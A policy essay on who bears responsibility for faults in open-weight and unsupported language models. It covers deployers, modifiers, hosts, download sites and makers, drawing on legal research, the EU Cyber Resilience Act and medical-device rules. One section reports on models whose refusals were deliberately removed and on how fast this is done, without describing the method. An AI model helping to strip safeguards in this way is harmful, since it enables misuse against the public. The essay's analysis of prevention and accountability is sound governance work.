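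Profit is the weakest of the five grounds for assigning responsibility. If it were the test, a volunteer who removed a model's refusals for fun would bear no responsibility, while a host that earned a few cents from a request it had no reason to suspect would bear some. Profit is more useful for deciding who can afford to pay for prevention or compensation.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier legal research to argue that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. In its account of the supply chain, developers know a model's limitations but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses the model understands that use best, but may never hear about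 faults already found upstream.

There are two ways for the same party to have both knowledge of a model and control over it. A company that rents out its model keeps control, so it can act on what it learns. Once a maker has released the weights, it can't take control back, so it can only pass its knowledge to whoever runs the copies.

### How much to ask of deployers

The argument for holding deployers responsible starts with their control over how a model is used. The charity decided to offer a chatbot to people facing eviction, and it can read their complaints, limit the chatbot's access and switch it off. If it could blame Meta for every bad answer, it would have little reason to pay for a filter or a replacement, because its neglect would mainly harm the tenants.

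The argument against holding deployers responsible is that they are often small and can't inspect a model's training. A charity with 12 staff, for example, has no realistic way to find a hidden backdoor. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation using an AI system may not know its risks: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may be unaware of the risks they have created, and some faults appear only when separately built parts run together.

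Each argument applies to different failures. A small charity can reasonably be excused for missing a hidden backdoor. Its size is a weak excuse for leaving an unused email account connected, and can't justify running a service it knows to be dangerous. The fairest test is whether a reasonable organisation with the same information and staff would have prevented the harm. The standard should be higher for uses that could lead to someone losing their home or their life.

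Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system, but would also hold suppliers accountable based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They wrote about systems that act without human approval, so their points about unpredictable actions apply only weakly to a chatbot that displays text, but their point about divided knowledge applies fully. Their call for more regulation of suppliers is somewhat more persuasive because Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped fund the research.

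They also identify a perverse incentive against careful monitoring, because it produces evidence that a regulator can later use against the organisation, while one that never looked can plead ignorance. The charity's sampled reviews and version records could put it in a worse legal position than a neighbour with no records. Regulators can reduce this incentive by counting prompt testing and correction in a deployer's favour, as Texas does, and by treating a failure to monitor as a fault in itself.

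### Three policies for modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways to regulate people who modify other companies' models, whether by fine-tuning them or by building software around them that changes how they work. Governments could impose duties on these modifiers, impose duties on the original developers, or pass no new regulation and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

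| Policy | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | Modifiers are numerous and varied; compliance could drive out small firms; some can't tell what they have broken |
| Duties on makers | The rules cover fewer, richer companies and build on work that many already do | Makers can't foresee every modification and might forbid harmless ones; many of the duties are impractical for open models |
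| Clearer liability law | Courts can deal with harms that nobody predicted | It works mainly after the harm, and injured people may struggle to prove fault |
| Voluntary guidance | Governments can issue it without new legislation and test ideas before making them compulsory | Those who most need to change can ignore it |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and duties for makers when governments regulate them. They would add duties for modifiers only if modified models continued to cause harm. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to expect unacceptable risk. Those modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

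This is a sensible way to spare hobbyists paperwork, but it would do little about old models. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with severe dangers from powerful models, such as help with biological weapons. An 8-billion-weight model from 2024 would probably fall outside such a regime, however badly someone had damaged its refusals. The voluntary guidance they propose also assumes that the maker is still active. It would advise modifiers to choose models whose makers accept incident reports and to report incidents promptly, but nobody may be reading those reports once support has ended.

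They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modification causing concrete harm. This may be because people rarely check whether the model involved in an incident had been modified. Recording the exact model file in every incident report would make this easy to check.

### What licences and contracts can do

A contract can shift responsibility between parties before anything goes wrong. Williams and colleagues note that it can include an *indemnity*, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, and that this can favour either party. They also cite OpenAI's business terms, which disclaim liability for what customers do to its models, and its terms of use, which ban getting around safety features. These two OpenAI clauses protect the maker but don't give customers a safer model.

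Terms of use vary between makers and change over time, so a deployer has to read the version that covers its own copy. How effective the terms can be also depends on whether the deployer downloaded the model or rents it.

| Subject | Licence for downloaded weights | Agreement for a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Warranties | A deployer that paid nothing has little power to demand promises about safety or accuracy | A paying customer can ask for promises, and a large one may get them |
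| Permitted use | The maker can set rules but usually can't see whether anyone follows them | The vendor can monitor requests and cut off a customer |
| Notice of retirement | The copy keeps working, so the deployer may not notice that support has ended | The service stops, so the notice period limits the time for testing a replacement |
| Added safeguards | The maker can ask for them, but the deployer has to install them | The vendor can run them itself, and the agreement should state which ones and whether they can change without notice |

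Customers can get better terms from suppliers when a regulator demands them. Reed and colleagues describe how the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires firms to ensure that the suppliers they outsource to disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI that acts on its own to resist making similar promises because the main risk is so hard to predict.

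A bank can probably get some of these terms, but a charity is unlikely to get any on its own. A sector body could publish a standard list of questions for its members to ask suppliers, starting with what faults are known, when support ends and how filters have changed.

### Lessons from medical devices and other software

Hospitals have dealt with unsupported computers for much longer. In 2023 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices*. The document treats a device as legacy when nobody can reasonably protect it against current cyber threats, regardless of its age.

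The IMDRF divides a medical device's life into development, full support, limited support and end of support. Responsibility passes gradually from the manufacturer to the hospital, and the IMDRF expects the manufacturer to give dates and security information early enough for the hospital to plan. A hospital that keeps an unsupported infusion pump might take it off the network, much as the charity disconnected its chatbot from the case files. The most useful idea for AI is that a maker handing over responsibility must also give deployers the information they need to manage the risk. If the maker simply stops communicating, deployers bear the risk without that information.

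The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns similar ideas into binding rules for digital products. Prighter's *Obligations of economic operators* gives the minimum support period as five years, or the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. At the time of purchase, manufacturers must state the month and year when support ends. During the support period, they must fix, withdraw or recall any product that doesn't meet the security requirements. A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. According to Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, security updates must stay available for at least ten years after their release, but the manufacturer doesn't have to write new ones once support ends.

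The reporting rules are even stricter. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited weakness has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send details, and 14 days after a remedy is available to send a final report. It must also tell affected users what they can do. According to Bootlin's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027.

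These rules would not cover many language models. The Act covers products supplied commercially, but not free, open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise. A free download isn't automatically exempt, because a company that gives software away to attract customers to a paid platform may still be acting commercially. The Act may also not cover a chatbot that people can reach only through a website.

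Even if the law covered every model, the comparison would fail in several ways. A security update usually fixes a particular vulnerability and leaves the rest of the program working as before. A change to a model's weights that blocks one kind of harmful request can also make the model refuse to help a tenant who wants to change her locks. Some model errors, such as giving the wrong eviction deadline, aren't security weaknesses. An infusion pump has one purpose and a known buyer, while a model can have thousands of purposes and anonymous users. And if someone has modified the model, an update made for the original weights may not suit the version that a deployer runs.

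### Stripped models and the limits of makers' duties

Some modifiers deliberately remove a model's refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of refusals by one common method in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the developer of one stripping tool claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. That is his own count, and download figures are unreliable, but the tenfold rise in listings is stronger evidence. He also claims to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

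A duty to support a model cannot make copies without refusals safer, because people who chose those copies would not install even a perfect patch from the maker. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories, who include makers and hosts with a commercial interest in open models, oppose early restrictions on those models.

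Google told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the removal of safeguards is a known challenge for all open models. A maker that expects this can't reasonably rely on its model's refusals when deciding whether release is safe. It should test a version without safeguards to see what that version could help someone do. Williams and colleagues likewise want makers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, and suggest modifiers could be exempt if the maker has shown that the model is safe enough even without safeguards.

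A maker can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less of it for anyone to extract from the model. The maker has to do this before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in The Irish Times that such a model might lack the knowledge to recognise malicious use.

Afterwards, download sites can restrict models made specifically for harmful purposes, although WXXI News quotes people who want unrestricted models for cybersecurity research or for simulating terrorist attacks. Removing a page doesn't remove existing copies, and the tool's developer is already preparing for takedowns. Clear labels would at least stop a charity from installing a stripped model by mistake.

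None of this weakens the case for supporting honest users of old models. The charity would install a good patch if it had one. Stripped models are a reason to put more duties before release, but a maker should still warn willing deployers about faults it has found.

### Which proposals are worth adopting

Stating a support period would be a small burden on makers if they could choose its length, and the charity would have known when to start looking for a replacement. A compulsory five years is harder to justify. For Llama 3.1 it would have run until July 2029, and a university or small laboratory might stop releasing weights if every release brought five years of work. But letting makers choose a shorter period because models quickly go out of date would be too generous, since Llama downloads kept rising after Meta dropped the family. A reasonable compromise would require every maker to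 state when support will end and set a minimum period only for large companies that profit from their releases.

Notice of known faults is the best of the proposals, because it informs the parties with control at low cost. However, attackers can use a detailed warning to exploit copies that nobody will ever fix. The maker can name the affected versions, the kind of failure and a workable control without publishing the prompts that cause it. Since the maker has no list of everyone who holds a copy, it can post the notice on the download page in a format that software can read. The Cyber Resilience Act provides that reporting a weakness doesn't by itself increase the reporter's liability. An equivalent rule for AI would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant of faults.

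Published patches for old versions would be valuable where many people run the same model. Because a patch can help one fine-tune and harm another, the maker should publish test results with each patch. Once support ends, a final package containing a list of known faults, test prompts, file hashes and advice on moving to another model would probably help more people than a promise of unfunded patches.

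Safeguards supplied by hosts would suit small customers that rent their models, because a host can spread the cost across many customers. Hosts should turn their filters on by default, let customers adjust them for legitimate work, and publish the filters' false-alarm rates.

Insurance is better at paying for harm than at preventing it. Suppose the charity has a 1% chance each year of a €50,000 claim. The expected loss is

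$$0.01 \times €50{,}000 = €500.$$

A filter that halved the risk would save the insurer €250 a year on average. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, it would pay for only 12.5 hours of staff time at €20 an hour. The cheapest set of controls in the charity's budget took 64 hours, not counting time spent reviewing alerts. An insurer could have more influence by refusing cover to a deployer that hadn't tested its chatbot. But it might also refuse to cover unsupported models at all, and the tenants who most need compensation would then be the least likely to get it.

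### A reasonable division

The table sets out an argument about what each party can fairly be asked to do. It doesn't describe anyone's legal duties.

| Party | While the maker supports the model | After support ends |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test the model with its safeguards removed before releasing weights; state when support will end; publish known faults, signed files and tested corrections | Keep the files, corrections and warnings available; publish a final list of faults and advice on replacement |
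| Modifier | Name the exact parent model; describe the changes; test refusals and harmless requests before and after; label any deliberate removal of safeguards | Pass on the maker's last warnings; mark the version as unsupported, or name someone who will maintain it |
| Host | Supply adjustable filters by default; tell customers before changing a model or filter; pass on reports of faults | Warn customers; keep the filters running; give enough notice of withdrawal to test a replacement |
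| Download site | Show each model's parent and support date; label stripped models and restrict those made for harm | Put a clear warning on the page and show any later fault notices |
| Deployer | Choose a suitable use; remove needless access; test the whole service; give users a way to reach a person; report faults | Set a date for replacement; tighten limits in the meantime; switch the model off if it can't be made safe enough for its use |
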